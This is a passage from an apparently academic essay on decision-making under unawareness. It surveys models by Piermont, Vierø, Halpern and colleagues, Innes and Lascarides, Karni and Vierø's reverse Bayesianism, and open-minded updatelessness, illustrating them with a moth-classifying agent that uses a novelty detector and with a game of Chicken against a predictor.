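The states *s* are the circumstances she can describe. E_s is an average over the payoffs she thinks possible in state *s*, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. The function φ applies to payoffs within a state, and u then applies to the average for each state. Walker and Dietz prove that she is averse to ignorance exactly when u is convex, meaning its graph curves upwards.

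For instance, let φ(z) = √z and u(y) = y², and suppose she gives the horse an even chance of having recovered. If it has, the bet pays $100 for certain, so φ gives 10 and u turns this back into 100. If it has not, she gets nothing, so the horse bet is worth 50 to her. Suppose she also thinks the oil price has an even chance of ending above $110, whether there is peace or war. The average of φ in each state is then 5, which u turns into 25. The opposite bet on oil is also worth 25, so she prefers the horse bet both times.

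These values can cost her money. She would accept $30 in place of the oil bet, and later accept another $30 in place of the opposite bet. She would end up with $60, when keeping both bets would have paid her $100 whatever happened to the price. She can avoid this by considering the two bets together, since she understands a pair that always pays $100, but she has to notice that they form such a pair.

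The same functions can apply to the flagged moth if the agent knows that release will lose either 20 or nothing but can't describe what determines which. If it measures payoffs as what remains of a stake of 20, release is worth 20(1 − *p*)² and deferring is worth 19. The agent should then defer when *p* is above about 0.025, half the earlier threshold. At *p* = 0.03, for example, it defers even though the expected loss from release is only 0.6, compared with 1 from deferring.

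An agent of Karni and Vierø's kind would use the same threshold if it put the loss from a novel moth at 40 instead of 20, so an observer could not use responses to flags to tell the two agents apart. The observer could do so by offering them opposite bets, because an agent that maximises expected utility never prefers both horse bets.

Walker and Dietz's model suits cases where the agent can at least put limits on the damage. A farmer whose only stake is this year's crop knows he can't lose more than the crop is worth, whatever the moth does. If nobody can say how bad the result might be, the agent cannot specify the range of payoffs the model requires, though it could still choose a single number for the unknown.

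### Paying to keep a choice open

Caution does not prove that an agent is aware of its unawareness, since an agent that knew every possible outcome might be just as cautious. In *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice*, Piermont (2017) looks for behaviour that only awareness of unawareness could explain.

In Piermont's example, Hal's mother will buy him a new phone in six months, and he has to tell her today which one to buy. If he knows about phones x, y and z but not what they will cost, he can leave her instructions such as "buy x if it costs less than $500, and otherwise buy y". A contingent plan like this does as well as waiting if it is detailed enough. But if Hal has never heard of z, he can't mention it in a plan. If he also suspects that there may be phones he hasn't heard of, he may prefer to wait, because no plan he can write is sure to get him the best phone. Without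 that suspicion, he would see no reason to wait.

In Piermont's model, a contingent plan *c* consists of a finite list of conditions and a phone for each, and exactly one of the conditions must be known to hold when the time comes. The plan is acceptable if, for every condition φ on the list,

K₀(K₁φ → (E(c(φ)) ∧ ∀a P₁(c(φ) ≥ a)))

K₀ and K₁ stand for what Hal explicitly knows today and in six months, E means that the phone exists, and P₁ means that in six months he does not know otherwise. So the formula requires Hal to know today that, whichever condition he later finds is true, the phone it prescribes will be available and he will not know of a better one.

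Piermont proves that an agent who is aware of every option always has an acceptable plan. She can work out everything she might know by the time of choice and write down the best option for each case, so she has no reason to pay for a delay. An agent who finds every plan unacceptable, and would rather pay to delay than commit to any of them, therefore reveals that she knows she may be unaware of something.

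The proofs rely on several assumptions:

- There are finitely many possible states, and each of them has a best option.
- Whatever the agent knows is true, and she can tell what she knows from what she does not know.
- She never loses knowledge or awareness.
- By the time of choice, her information settles which options exist, even if she is unaware of some of them.

Piermont also describes how to run the test without naming any option that the agent has not thought of, since naming it would make her aware of it. The experimenter asks her to write her own plan and state the payment she would need to commit to it, and then draws an amount at random. If the amount is at least what she asked for, she receives it and the plan takes effect. Otherwise she chooses later. She does best to answer honestly, and an agent who is aware of every option asks for nothing.

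Karni and Vierø suggest a different sign. A patient might bet that the new medicine is more likely to succeed but then take the old one. If she had only success and failure in mind, this would make no sense, because betting on a medicine would turn out well in exactly the same cases as taking it. Piermont objects that anyone using their model must first know which outcomes the patient is aware of. His own test does not require this, because the agent supplies the options.

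Halpern and Rêgo's formula requires the agent to know that there is something she is unaware of, but the test shows only that Piermont's agent knows there may be. In one of his examples, the agent is aware of both options that exist, but she is justifiably unsure whether there is a better third one, and so she rejects every plan.

An agent can also be aware of her unawareness and still accept a plan. Hal may be sure there are phones he has never heard of but expect none of them to suit him. Accepting a plan therefore does not show that someone thinks they have considered everything.

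People can also pay to delay for other reasons. Piermont points out that someone may avoid committing to a plan because no court could check its conditions. If Hal's plan says "buy x if I have come to prefer it", his mother has to take his word for it. The theorems also assume that writing a plan costs nothing, so a busy person who would pay $5 to avoid writing fifty instructions could seem aware of her unawareness. Merely wanting to keep more options open is even weaker evidence, since Piermont shows that an agent who is aware of every option can want this too.

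### Planning over several periods

Hal makes one purchase, but the moth agent faces new photographs every night and may discover new outcomes. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the model of the two medicines to a series of choices.

The number of possible histories grows quickly. With two actions and one known outcome, there are four states in the first period, because each action leads either to the known outcome or to something new. If neither action brings anything new, the next period also has four states. If one does, there are two known outcomes and so nine states, and if both do, there may be three known outcomes and sixteen states. This gives 4 + 9 + 9 + 16 = 38 histories after two periods and 618 after three. A standard model that begins with four states has 16 histories after two periods and 64 after three.

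The agent can still rank every plan she can describe. For each plan, she calculates the expected utility of each period, gives less weight to later periods, and uses a single number for every outcome she can't yet describe. But the best plan may not remain the best, because discovering an outcome changes what she can take into account.

For example, suppose the moth agent assigns a utility of −20 to unforeseen effects and plans to stop releasing any species that turns out to have one. It then discovers that the caterpillars of one such species clear an invasive weed from the nearby pasture, which is worth +30. The best choice is now to keep releasing that species. The agent could not have included this exception in its plan because it had never thought of the effect. Vierø's agent may therefore change her plan, though she still considers the original plan right given what she was aware of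 when she made it.

Vierø assumes that the number assigned to the unknown stays the same after each discovery. She calls this perhaps the most controversial of her axioms, since it means that a bad discovery does not lead the agent to expect worse from the remaining unknowns. She argues that the agent can reasonably keep the same outlook because it knows nothing about how the values of undiscovered outcomes are distributed. This seems hard to maintain after a long run of similar results. If ten unforeseen effects in a row had damaged crops, most engineers would increase the 20, with some evidence for doing so.

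### A system that defers on every flag

A system that sends every flagged photograph to the museum does not pass Piermont's test, even though it accepts a loss of 1 each time it defers. "If there is a flag, defer" is a contingent plan whose condition and action the system can both describe. An agent who was aware of every possibility could adopt the same plan just because the expected loss from release was too high.

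To run the test, an engineer could ask the system on Monday for a set of rules for Friday's photographs, covering every flag and every reply the museum might send. The system would have to either assign one action to each case or pay to leave the choice open until Friday. A system built to defer would submit its usual rule and pay nothing.

Even a system that was aware of its unawareness might accept a plan in the moth case. In Piermont's example, Hal is unaware of some of the options, whereas the moth agent lacks only the idea of certain species. If the agent can only keep or release a moth, and the museum can only reply "keep" or "release", it can plan to follow the museum's recommendation. If it trusts the museum, this plan does as well as waiting. The agent has a reason to give something up to delay its choice only if it might learn of a new action, or learn something relevant that none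 of its conditions could have described.

A programmer could also build a system that refuses every plan and always pays. Piermont's result would not show that this system was aware of anything, because he assumes that choices reflect what the agent knows. The engineer could check by telling the system that the museum will be closed all week and that it will therefore learn nothing new by Friday. The system should stop paying if it delays because it expects to learn of something it cannot yet describe, but it will pay as before if the refusal is fixed in its program.

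The engineer may pass the test even if her system fails it. Suppose she could write a rule for every flag but prefers to pay a colleague to stay on call, so that they can decide together what to do once they see the moth. If the rules would have been easy to write and enforce, her choice suggests that she thinks a moth might require a response she has not thought of.

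## From a flag to a new possibility

An engineer who keeps a colleague on call expects the two of them to work out what a strange moth is and what to do with it. Getting from a flag to that point takes five steps:

1. Somebody gathers the flagged cases instead of throwing them away.
2. Somebody sorts them into groups that may have a common cause.
3. Somebody forms a concept for one of the groups, such as "species 101", which settles what else would belong to it.
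4. The agent assigns a probability to the new possibility.
5. The agent works out what its actions would lead to if the possibility held, and puts a value on those results.

Awareness grows at step 3, because that is when the agent becomes able to entertain a new proposition. The detector contributes only to step 1, by choosing which photographs go into the pile.

The flagged photographs are a poor guide to what is new, because most of them show familiar moths. In the earlier example, where 1 per cent of all photographs show a new species, only 95 of every 590 flagged photographs do. Those 95 may stand out as a group if they all belong to one species, but they form no group if each belongs to a different one. The largest group could easily be familiar moths photographed in infrared.

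A correct group still needs a rule for classifying new cases before it is a concept, because "the moths in this pile" does not cover a moth that arrives tomorrow. If an entomologist notices that all the moths in the pile have a forked vein in the hindwing, she can decide whether tomorrow's moth belongs with them. She can then ask what caterpillars of this kind eat, which the agent needs to know before it can put a value on releasing a moth.

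Researchers have built several learning systems that can take in possibilities missing from their initial models. None of the three below starts from a novelty detector. They differ in which of the five steps they carry out and which they assume someone else has done.

### Searching for new actions

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) studies an agent that may be unaware of some of its own actions. It starts from a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that takes actions to move between states and collects rewards, and adds an action called "explore" to those the agent knows. Exploring leaves the agent in the same state but may reveal an action it had not thought of. For the moth agent, exploring could mean asking the museum what else it might do with a specimen, and the museum might suggest photographing it in ultraviolet light.

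The chance of success is D(j, t), the probability that the agent discovers an action on its t-th attempt in a state, given that *j* actions remain undiscovered there and all earlier attempts have failed. The hardest case is a single undiscovered action. The agent can learn to act near-optimally, meaning as close as anyone likes to the best achievable average reward and with probability as close as anyone likes to 1, if

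D(1,1) + D(1,2) + D(1,3) + … = ∞

If this sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour when the undiscovered action would improve the agent's reward. The probability that *t* attempts all fail is the product (1 − D(1,1))(1 − D(1,2))…(1 − D(1,*t*)), which shrinks to zero only if the sum grows without limit. The table compares three ways the chance of success might change.

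| D(1, t) | Chance that 10 attempts all fail | Chance that 1,000 attempts all fail | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 every time | 0.90 | 0.00004 | 0 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 0.55 | 0.5005 | 0.5 |

The bottom row is an example from Halpern and colleagues. The agent knows that exactly one action is missing and how valuable it is, but still has less than a 50% chance of ever finding it. Knowing that a valuable action exists does not help the agent find it. Halpern and colleagues point out that a mathematician may likewise know that a proof of P ≠ NP (a famous unsolved problem in computer science) would be very valuable without having any idea what the proof is.

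When the sum is infinite, its rate of growth determines how long learning takes. If the sum up to attempt *T* grows at least as fast as the logarithm of *T*, the agent can learn in polynomial time. If it grows only as fast as the logarithm of that logarithm, learning may take exponential time. Halpern and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves these learning times without knowing how many states or actions there are. In each state it explores until the sum of the discovery probabilities reaches ln(4N/δ), where *N* is its current upper limit on the number of states and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With one state, δ at 0.05 and a 1 per cent chance of discovery on each attempt, it stops exploring after 439 attempts.

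All this depends on the agent having the right values for D, which depend on what it is looking for. Someone looking for the power button on a new phone should expect her chance of success to rise as she rules out places, while someone looking for a proof may reasonably become less hopeful. A flag might be a good reason to start exploring, but the moth agent could not learn from it how likely the museum was to come up with anything, or when to stop asking.

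Halpern and colleagues regard undiscovered states as a smaller problem, because an agent that lands in one can try its known actions there and see what happens. A moth agent that can keep or release a specimen can try both with a new species, but it cannot try ultraviolet photography until someone thinks of it. The model does not describe how anyone thinks of it, since "explore" stands for the whole process of forming the concept.

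### Learning from an expert

*Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) introduces an agent that learns partly by trial and error and partly by talking to an expert. Its opening example is a farmer whose barley comes up deformed, although he used what he believed were the best seed and fertiliser. A neighbour explains that a fungus has infected the crop, that it spreads in hot weather, and that fungicide would have prevented it. The farmer had no concept of the fungus and did not know that he could apply fungicide.

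The agent's model of its problem lists the variables, which of them affect which, and the reward for each outcome. The agent can discover in two ways that its list of variables is too short. First, if two seasons agree on every variable it knows but bring different rewards, something else must have differed. Second, the expert may recommend opposite actions in two situations that look the same to the agent. Since she never gives false advice, the agent concludes that it is unaware of some variable "but does not know its name".

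This is close to what Halpern and Rêgo's formula describes, a belief that one is unaware of something, with no particular candidate in mind. The belief follows logically if rewards depend only on the state and the expert is reliable, whereas a detector's flag only makes novelty more probable. The evidence also comes from comparing results instead of inputs, so it could have revealed the conservationist's gap if she had seen her moth eat cactus one year and native plants the next in conditions that looked identical to her.

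The agent then asks the expert what was different, and she might reply that the temperature was high. If the agent has never heard of temperature, it adds the variable to its list. Innes and colleagues assume that the agent can observe temperature from then on, and that the expert introduces at most one new term per message. These assumptions remove most of the difficulty of step 3. By contrast, a moth agent that heard the words "species 101" would still have to learn to recognise a moth of that species.

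Next, the agent must fit the new variable into its beliefs about causes. Innes and colleagues have it move a small share of each existing hypothesis's probability, 10 per cent in their main experiments, to a version of that hypothesis with the new variable added. Suppose the farmer thought with probability 0.7 that yield depends on fertiliser alone, and with probability 0.3 that it depends on fertiliser and rain. When he learns of the fungus, these fall to 0.63 and 0.27, which keeps them in the ratio 7 to 3. The hypothesis that yield depends on fertiliser and fungus gets 0.07, and the one with all three causes gets 0.03.

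He cannot go back and check which earlier harvests had the fungus. The agent therefore discards its old counts but keeps the probabilities it drew from them as a starting point for new data.

Innes and colleagues tested the agent on ten randomly generated problems. Each had 21 yes-or-no variables, seven of which the agent controlled, and rewards between 0 and 50. The agent began aware of only two variables and received 3,000 pieces of evidence, a mixture of trials and messages. The table shows how far each agent's reward per decision still fell short of the best possible policy's at the end, averaged over 100 runs. It covers the problems on which the main agent did best and worst.

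| Agent | Loss on its best problem | Loss on its worst problem |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent: starts with 2 variables and adds others | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Same, but resets its beliefs about causes at each discovery | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Never adds a variable | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| Aware of all 21 variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Adding variables clearly produced a better final policy, and keeping old beliefs helped, but the gain in total reward over the whole run was much smaller. On the best problem, the main agent collected 70,043 and the agent that never added a variable collected 69,541, a difference of less than 1 per cent. This is partly because every message took up a turn in which the agent could have earned a reward. With an impatient expert, who sent up to 15 times as many messages, the total fell to 48,726. Being aware of everything from the start also had a drawback, since that agent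 often took three to eight times as long to compute its answers.

*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) extends the approach to tasks that need a series of actions. The expert mentions a better action when the agent does badly enough, explains apparent contradictions in her advice, and names a missing variable when the agent cannot explain its rewards. Innes and Lascarides prove that the agent's average loss eventually falls to a level the expert will tolerate, provided that the best policy is sure to finish the task and that each variable sometimes affects which action is best.

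In one test, a robot had to buy coffee and bring it to its owner, preferably without getting wet. At first it knew of only one action, moving, and one variable, whether the owner had coffee. It learned the best policy, and learned it faster when it kept its old beliefs after each discovery. With a more tolerant expert, the robot typically learned to deliver the coffee but never discovered that it could take an umbrella, because the penalty for getting wet was too small for the expert to speak up. What an agent becomes aware of in this way depends on what the expert thinks is worth interrupting it for.

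A factory task with 14 actions and 774,144 combinations of state and action gave similar results. The agent started out aware of four actions and one variable (whether two parts were connected), and it still converged on the best policy.

### Reaching a state that was not on the list

The agent in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* has no expert. It becomes aware of a state by reaching it, and initially gives that state the average value of the states it already knows. If it knows three states worth 4, 6 and 8, the new one starts at 6, and the agent corrects this value with later experience.

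The paper calls this starting value "noninformative" because the agent knows nothing about the new state. But the average depends on how the agent divides what it knows into states. If it had counted the state worth 8 as two states, each worth 8, the new state would start at 6.5.

The method also needs an assumption about the states the agent has not reached, which the paper calls the homeland condition. With high probability, no unknown state *s* is better than the average of the known ones:

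V\*(s) ≤ average of V\*(ŝ) over all known states ŝ

Here V\* is the reward the agent can expect from a state onwards if it acts as well as possible. The paper compares the agent to a spacecraft that leaves its home planet for places that are probably worse. The learning algorithm needs this assumption because it relies on never underestimating a state's value. It keeps an upper estimate of each value and tries whatever looks best, so disappointing results correct estimates that are too high. If a new state were better than average, its starting estimate might be too low, and the agent might not go back and correct it.

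The main result is a bound on regret, the total reward that the agent loses during learning compared with an agent that acted optimally throughout. With high probability, after *T* episodes of *H* steps each, in a world of *S* states and *A* actions, the regret is at most of the order of

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T

if one ignores constants and logarithmic factors. The bound grows more slowly than *T*, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The term H²S√T does not appear in the bound for the method that the paper adapts, which knows all the states in advance. It is no larger than √(H³SAT) only if *A* is at least *H* times *S*. An agent with 100 states, episodes of 10 steps and 5 actions falls far short of this, and for that agent the extra term is about 14 times as large as √(H³SAT). The paper's claim to match the best existing methods therefore holds only when actions greatly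 outnumber states.

The proof also assumes that any action in any state has at least a certain minimum probability of leading to any other state. For 10,000 episodes of 10 steps, and a 5 per cent chance that the guarantee fails, the minimum is about 0.4 per cent. The agent is then very likely to have reached every state within 100 episodes, the square root of the total. This assumption excludes the more troubling kind of unawareness, in which an agent could go for years without meeting what it has missed, just as a trap on a lawn might never catch a moth that lives only in the wood.

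Whether this agent's awareness grows in the philosophers' sense depends on what it gains from reaching a state. After its first visit, it passes Steele and Stefánsson's test because it can factor the new state into a decision. Its table now holds a value for that state, so it can plan to return there or stay away.

But the model assumes that the agent recognises the state when it comes back, which means it is already settled which observations count as the same state. The moth agent's flags do not group observations in this way. The agent could give every flagged photograph its own entry, but none of those entries would apply to the next moth. Meeting something unlisted is therefore awareness growth only if the agent can form a concept of what it has met.

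An agent can also become aware of something without encountering it. The farmer could have read about the fungus in a year when his barley was healthy.

### Making room for a new hypothesis

Once the moth agent has the concept of species 101, it has to find a probability for it, although the probabilities of the species on its list already add up to 1. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that it should take the probability from the existing possibilities in proportion. If π gives the agent's probabilities before the discovery and π\* gives them afterwards, then for any two states *s* and *s′* that it already considered possible,

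π(s) / π(s′) = π\*(s) / π\*(s′)

Suppose the agent has narrowed the next moth down to three species. The table shows its probabilities before it hears of species 101, and after it assigns the new species a probability of 0.2 or 0.5.

| Species | Before | After, with 0.2 for species 101 | After, with 0.5 for species 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 73 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
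| 101 | – | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Species 12, 40 and 73 stay in the ratio 5 to 3 to 2. If the agent later learned that the moth was not from species 101, ordinary conditioning would restore their original probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The rule gets its name because it reverses this conditioning step.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. The most important is that a discovery should not change how an agent ranks two options that differ only in the states it already had in mind. For example, before the discovery the agent is indifferent between winning $10 if the moth is species 12 and winning $10 if it is species 40 or 73, since each has a probability of 0.5. Neither bet pays if the moth is species 101, so hearing of that species gives the agent no reason to prefer one bet to the other. The agent remains indifferent under the probabilities in the table, because the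 two bets are still equally likely to win, at either 0.4 each or 0.25 each.

They apply the rule to three kinds of discovery. Columbus found a new consequence of sailing west, a continent he had not considered as a possible outcome. The physicists who achieved a nuclear chain reaction found a new act that produced consequences people already knew about, electricity and explosions. In Panama, French doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. When people later learned how the disease spread, they discovered a link between an act and a consequence that they had already known separately.

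A new link raises the probability of something from zero, which conditioning can never do. A new act divides each old state into a group of new ones, according to what the act would bring about. The rule then preserves the ratios between the probabilities of these groups.

The rule does not set the probability of the new possibility, so the columns for 0.2 and 0.5 both obey it. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory also doesn't specify where an agent's first probabilities come from. That is fair, but a Bayesian agent needs to choose its starting probabilities only once, while an agent whose awareness keeps growing has to choose a new number at every discovery. Flags could help it choose that number only after somebody had sorted them and counted the new moths.

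### Objections to keeping the ratios

Philosophers including Anna Mahtani, Steele and Stefánsson have given counterexamples to reverse Bayesianism. An example about moths can illustrate two ways the rule may go wrong.

In one, the agent can describe its old possibilities in more than one way. Suppose it gives species 12 a probability of 0.6 and species 40 a probability of 0.4. Species 12 has banded wings and species 40 has plain ones, so the agent also gives 0.6 to "banded" and 0.4 to "plain". It then hears of species 101, which has banded wings, and gives it 0.2. If it keeps the ratio between the two old species, it must give them 0.48 and 0.32. "Banded" then rises to 0.68, and its ratio to "plain" rises from 1.5 to more than 2. If the agent keeps the ratio between "banded" and "plain" instead, species 12 falls to 0.4, the same as species 40. It cannot keep both ratios unless it gives species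 101 zero probability.

A defender can reply that the rule protects only the ratios between the agent's original states, and that the states here are species, not wing patterns. This makes the rule consistent, but its result then depends on how someone listed the states. An engineer who had sorted moths by wing pattern would see species 101 as a finer division of "banded" and would keep the ratio between the patterns. The discovery doesn't show which list is better.

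The other difficulty is that a new possibility can undermine the evidence for an old one. Suppose either species 12 or species 40 lives in a meadow, and the agent at first considers them equally likely. It then finds round holes in the leaves. It believes that such holes appear in 80 per cent of the meadows where species 12 lives and 20 per cent of those where species 40 lives, so it raises the probability of species 12 to 0.8. Then somebody mentions a beetle the agent had never thought of, which makes the same holes. The holes are now weaker evidence for species 12, so the 4 to 1 ratio between the two species' probabilities should fall, but under the rule it stays the same.

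One reply is to apply the rule to the probabilities the agent held before it saw the holes. The two species were equally likely then, and the agent can keep that ratio when it hears of the beetle, then work through the evidence again with the beetle included. If the agent thinks the beetle has an even chance of living in the meadow, whichever moth lives there, and that the beetle always leaves holes, then the probability of holes is 0.9 with species 12 and 0.6 with species 40. After seeing holes, the agent therefore assigns 0.6 to species 12 and 0.4 to species 40, instead of 0.8 and 0.2.

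This seems the right answer, but the agent reaches it by going back to its starting point rather than by adjusting its current beliefs, which would have been simpler. Macé, Clifton and Kollin similarly have their agent set a new prior when its awareness grows. The agent's method here can also fail if the new possibility affects the starting probabilities. If the agent had heard of a parasite that kills only species 12, it would have had reason to think species 12 less likely even before it looked at any leaves.

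Steele and Stefánsson accept that awareness growth can change an agent's beliefs in radical and unpredictable ways, and discuss a restricted form of reverse Bayesianism. One natural restriction, suggested by the meadow example, is to keep the ratio between two old possibilities only when the new one has no bearing on which of them is more likely. Innes and Lascarides's agents did well by keeping their old beliefs, but the new possibilities in their problems may have had little bearing on which old ones were more likely. A bad starting point also matters less to an agent that can correct it over thousands of further trials than to one that must act on the first moth.

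Christoph Becker and colleagues have tested experimentally whether people revise their beliefs after unforeseen events as reverse Bayesianism predicts. Such an experiment can show whether people follow the rule, but not whether they should, so it cannot settle the dispute over the counterexamples.

### How much remains unknown

In *Awareness of Unawareness*, the paper about the two medicines, Karni and Vierø find that an agent's sense of its own ignorance may shrink, grow or stay the same after a discovery, even though there is one less thing left to discover.

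Suppose the moth agent gives probability 0.54 to species 12, 0.36 to species 40 and 0.10 to the catch-all. It then learns of species 101 and gives it 0.05. In each "after" column of the table, the probabilities of species 12 and species 40 stay in the ratio 3 to 2, as reverse Bayesianism requires.

| | Before | After: ignorance shrinks | After: no change | After: ignorance grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
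| Species 12 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Species 40 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Species 101 | – | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Catch-all | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Any of these can be reasonable, depending on what else the agent learns along with the new species. If the entomologist says that hers was the last unlisted moth in a thorough survey, the catch-all should shrink. If she says that species 101 belongs to a large family that nobody has looked for in this region, it should grow. If she only describes the species, it might stay the same.

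These differences can change what the agent does with the next moth. Suppose that species 101 proves harmless, that releasing a moth of an unknown species causes an average loss of 15, and that sending any moth to the museum causes a loss of 1. Before the discovery, release had an expected loss of 1.5, so the agent deferred. If the catch-all probability falls to 0.05, the expected loss falls to 0.75 and the agent should release the moth. If it rises to 0.20, the expected loss doubles to 3. The average loss from an unknown species stays at 15 throughout, as it would in Vierø's model.

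## Whether a flag can license an updateless agent to change its policy

An agent that decides about each moth separately can use its new probabilities as soon as it has them. An updateless agent instead follows a policy it chose using its prior. If that prior left out species 101, the agent can either keep a policy chosen without considering the species or follow some rule for replacing the policy.

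### Closed-minded and open-minded updatelessness

Macé and colleagues describe both kinds of agent. A closed-mindedly updateless agent ignores awareness growth and keeps to its current plan. Nobody can talk it out of a good plan by mentioning something new, but it will also keep to a disastrous plan if its prior left out something important. Sometimes it cannot follow the plan at all. A player who plans a move and then discovers that the rules forbid it has no instructions for what to do instead, so she would have to pick the closest legal plan or reconsider.

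Whenever its awareness grows, an open-mindedly updateless agent adopts the prior it now thinks it should have held at the start, covering everything it can now conceive of. It then switches to the policy that is best by that prior, choosing only among policies that agree with what it has already done. For example, a moth agent that has released forty moths can no longer adopt a policy of keeping them. Macé and colleagues call this version "ex-ante optimal" because the agent still judges its policies from the starting point.

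Setting a new prior in this way differs from conditioning. Suppose the museum reports that the moth now in the trap belongs to species 101, which eats crops. A conditioning agent becomes almost certain that it is holding a crop pest. An open-minded agent asks what probability it should have assigned to such a moth before the season began, and which policy would have been best given that probability.

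Macé and colleagues leave open how an agent should arrive at the prior it "should have held". They would like the agent to have general principles for setting priors in any awareness state, which it might revise on reflection. Reverse Bayesianism could be one such principle, although they accept that it has counterexamples.

The idea came from a worry that advanced AI systems will commit themselves too early. In some kinds of bargaining, whoever commits first has the advantage, so a system may commit before it has thought of, say, what the other side considers fair.

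### Alice and the crazy predictor

The main example is the game of Chicken described earlier, in which Alice gets 0 if only she dares, −1 if only the predictor dares, and −10 if both do. A normal predictor foresees her response and dares only if she would swerve.

Macé and colleagues then add a "crazy" predictor, who dares whatever Alice's policy is. The label also covers predictors who dare by mistake. Let p(C) be Alice's prior probability that she faces a crazy predictor. If she always dares, she gets 0 against a normal predictor and −10 against a crazy one, so her expected payoff is −10p(C). If she swerves whenever the predictor dares, both kinds dare and she always gets −1. Swerving is therefore better when p(C) is above 1/10.

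| p(C) | Always dare | Swerve when the predictor dares | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | Dare |
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −1 | Dare |
| 0.10 | −1 | −1 | Equal |
| 0.50 | −5 | −1 | Swerve |

Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She expects a predictor to swerve if she always dares, so she adopts that policy, but the predictor dares. Macé and colleagues assume that this makes her aware of crazy predictors. A closed-minded Alice dares anyway, while an open-minded Alice asks what p(C) should have been at the start. If she splits her probability evenly between normal and crazy predictors, p(C) is 0.5 and she swerves. Macé and colleagues consider the even split unrealistic and suggest she might instead consider how evolution could have shaped the predictors she is likely to meet.

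If she settles on 0.05, she dares, even though she can work out that this predictor must be crazy, since a normal one would have swerved. She dares expecting to lose 10, for the same reason that an updateless agent pays Omega after the coin has landed tails. Awareness growth thus lets an open-minded agent reconsider its policy, but the agent may still keep it.

### When a surprise brings no discovery

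In this story, Alice sees a move that should not have happened and, at the same time, thinks of a kind of predictor that would make it. If a novelty detector flags the dare as unlike anything in her model of predictors, she knows the move was unexpected but has not worked out what kind of predictor would make it.

The missing explanation matters because different explanations favour different policies. Macé and colleagues mention in a footnote that Alice might instead suspect that her senses deceived her and that the predictor really swerved. Daring would then get her 0. If she suspects a crazy predictor and thinks p(C) should have been above 0.1, she should swerve. The flag is the same in both cases, so she cannot use it to choose between the policies.

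Macé and colleagues distinguish three situations in which Alice might have to move:

- She has seen the predictor swerve.
- She has seen it dare but can conceive only of normal predictors.
- She has seen it dare and can conceive of crazy ones too.

They assume that a dare always brings the crazy predictor to mind, so their Alice never stays in the middle situation. An Alice with only a flag may be stuck there. If the flag adds nothing to what she can conceive of, her awareness has not grown, and an open-minded Alice dares, just as a closed-minded one does.

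*Unintended Consequences* relies on a similar assumption. In its leading example, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras, and local people start breeding cobras to collect it. When the number of snakes rises, which he had thought impossible, he adopts the correct model and withdraws the bounty. He can do this because the modeller has specified what he will believe after each observation he thought impossible. The paper treats these beliefs as the modeller's description of his later behaviour, not as beliefs he consciously holds beforehand. A detector could have flagged the rise in snakes, but the governor would still have needed to hear about the breeding.

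So what a bare flag permits depends on what the agent could conceive of when it chose its policy, and on whether that policy already covers flags.

### Flags that the agent foresaw

The moth agent knew from the start that its detector would sometimes flag photographs. At the earlier rates and losses (20 for releasing a novel moth, 1 for deferring), releasing every flagged moth loses 1,900 over 10,000 photographs, while deferring on all 590 flags loses 590. The agent can calculate this before it sees any moths, so it adopts the policy of deferring on every flag.

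An agent that conditions on each flag compares the same two totals, each divided by 590, so it makes the same choice as the updateless agent. The updateless agent defers because deferring is already part of its policy, so it doesn't need to revise that policy.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, explain when this agreement holds. Let φ be the agent's choice of how to respond to one particular observation, such as a flag. Its expected utility is an average over everything it might observe:

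E(u | φ) = Σ_o p(o | φ) E(u | φ, o)

Here p(o | φ) is the probability of observation *o* given that choice, and E(u | φ, o) is the agent's expected utility given both. If the choice has a negligible effect on how probable each observation is and on how well the agent does after the other observations, only the flagged case affects the comparison, and the updateless agent acts as if it had updated on the flag. Moths satisfy this condition because they do not predict what the agent will do with them.

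### A flag in a game with a predictor

Predictors can violate the condition. In one example, a type that Alice cannot describe replaces the crazy predictor. This type always dares, and Alice gives it a prior probability *q*. She assigns a value *v* to daring against it, much as Karni and Vierø's patient assigns a utility to the unknown. If she swerves against it, she gets −1 as usual. Her detector flags the encounter whenever the predictor dares.

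If Alice's policy is to dare even after a flag, normal predictors swerve and she gets 0 against them. The undescribed type dares and she gets *v*, so the policy is worth qv. If her policy is to swerve after a flag, every predictor dares and she gets −1. With q = 0.05 and v = −10, the results are:

| Policy | Against a normal predictor (0.95) | Against the undescribed type (0.05) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
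| Dare after a flag | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| Swerve after a flag | −1 | −1 | −1 |

An updateless Alice dares. The flag was foreseen, her policy already covered it, and she keeps to it.

An Alice who conditions on the flag does worse. She reasons that a normal predictor would have swerved, so the flag proves that she is facing the undescribed type. She then swerves, because swerving gets her −1 and daring gets her −10. But a normal predictor knows that she reasons this way, so it dares, which produces a flag. Flags now appear in every game, so they no longer show which type she is facing, and she gets −1 every time.

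In the formula, her response to a flag raises the probability of a flag from 0.05 to 1. She cannot judge the response only from games in which a flag appears, because the response affects which games those are.

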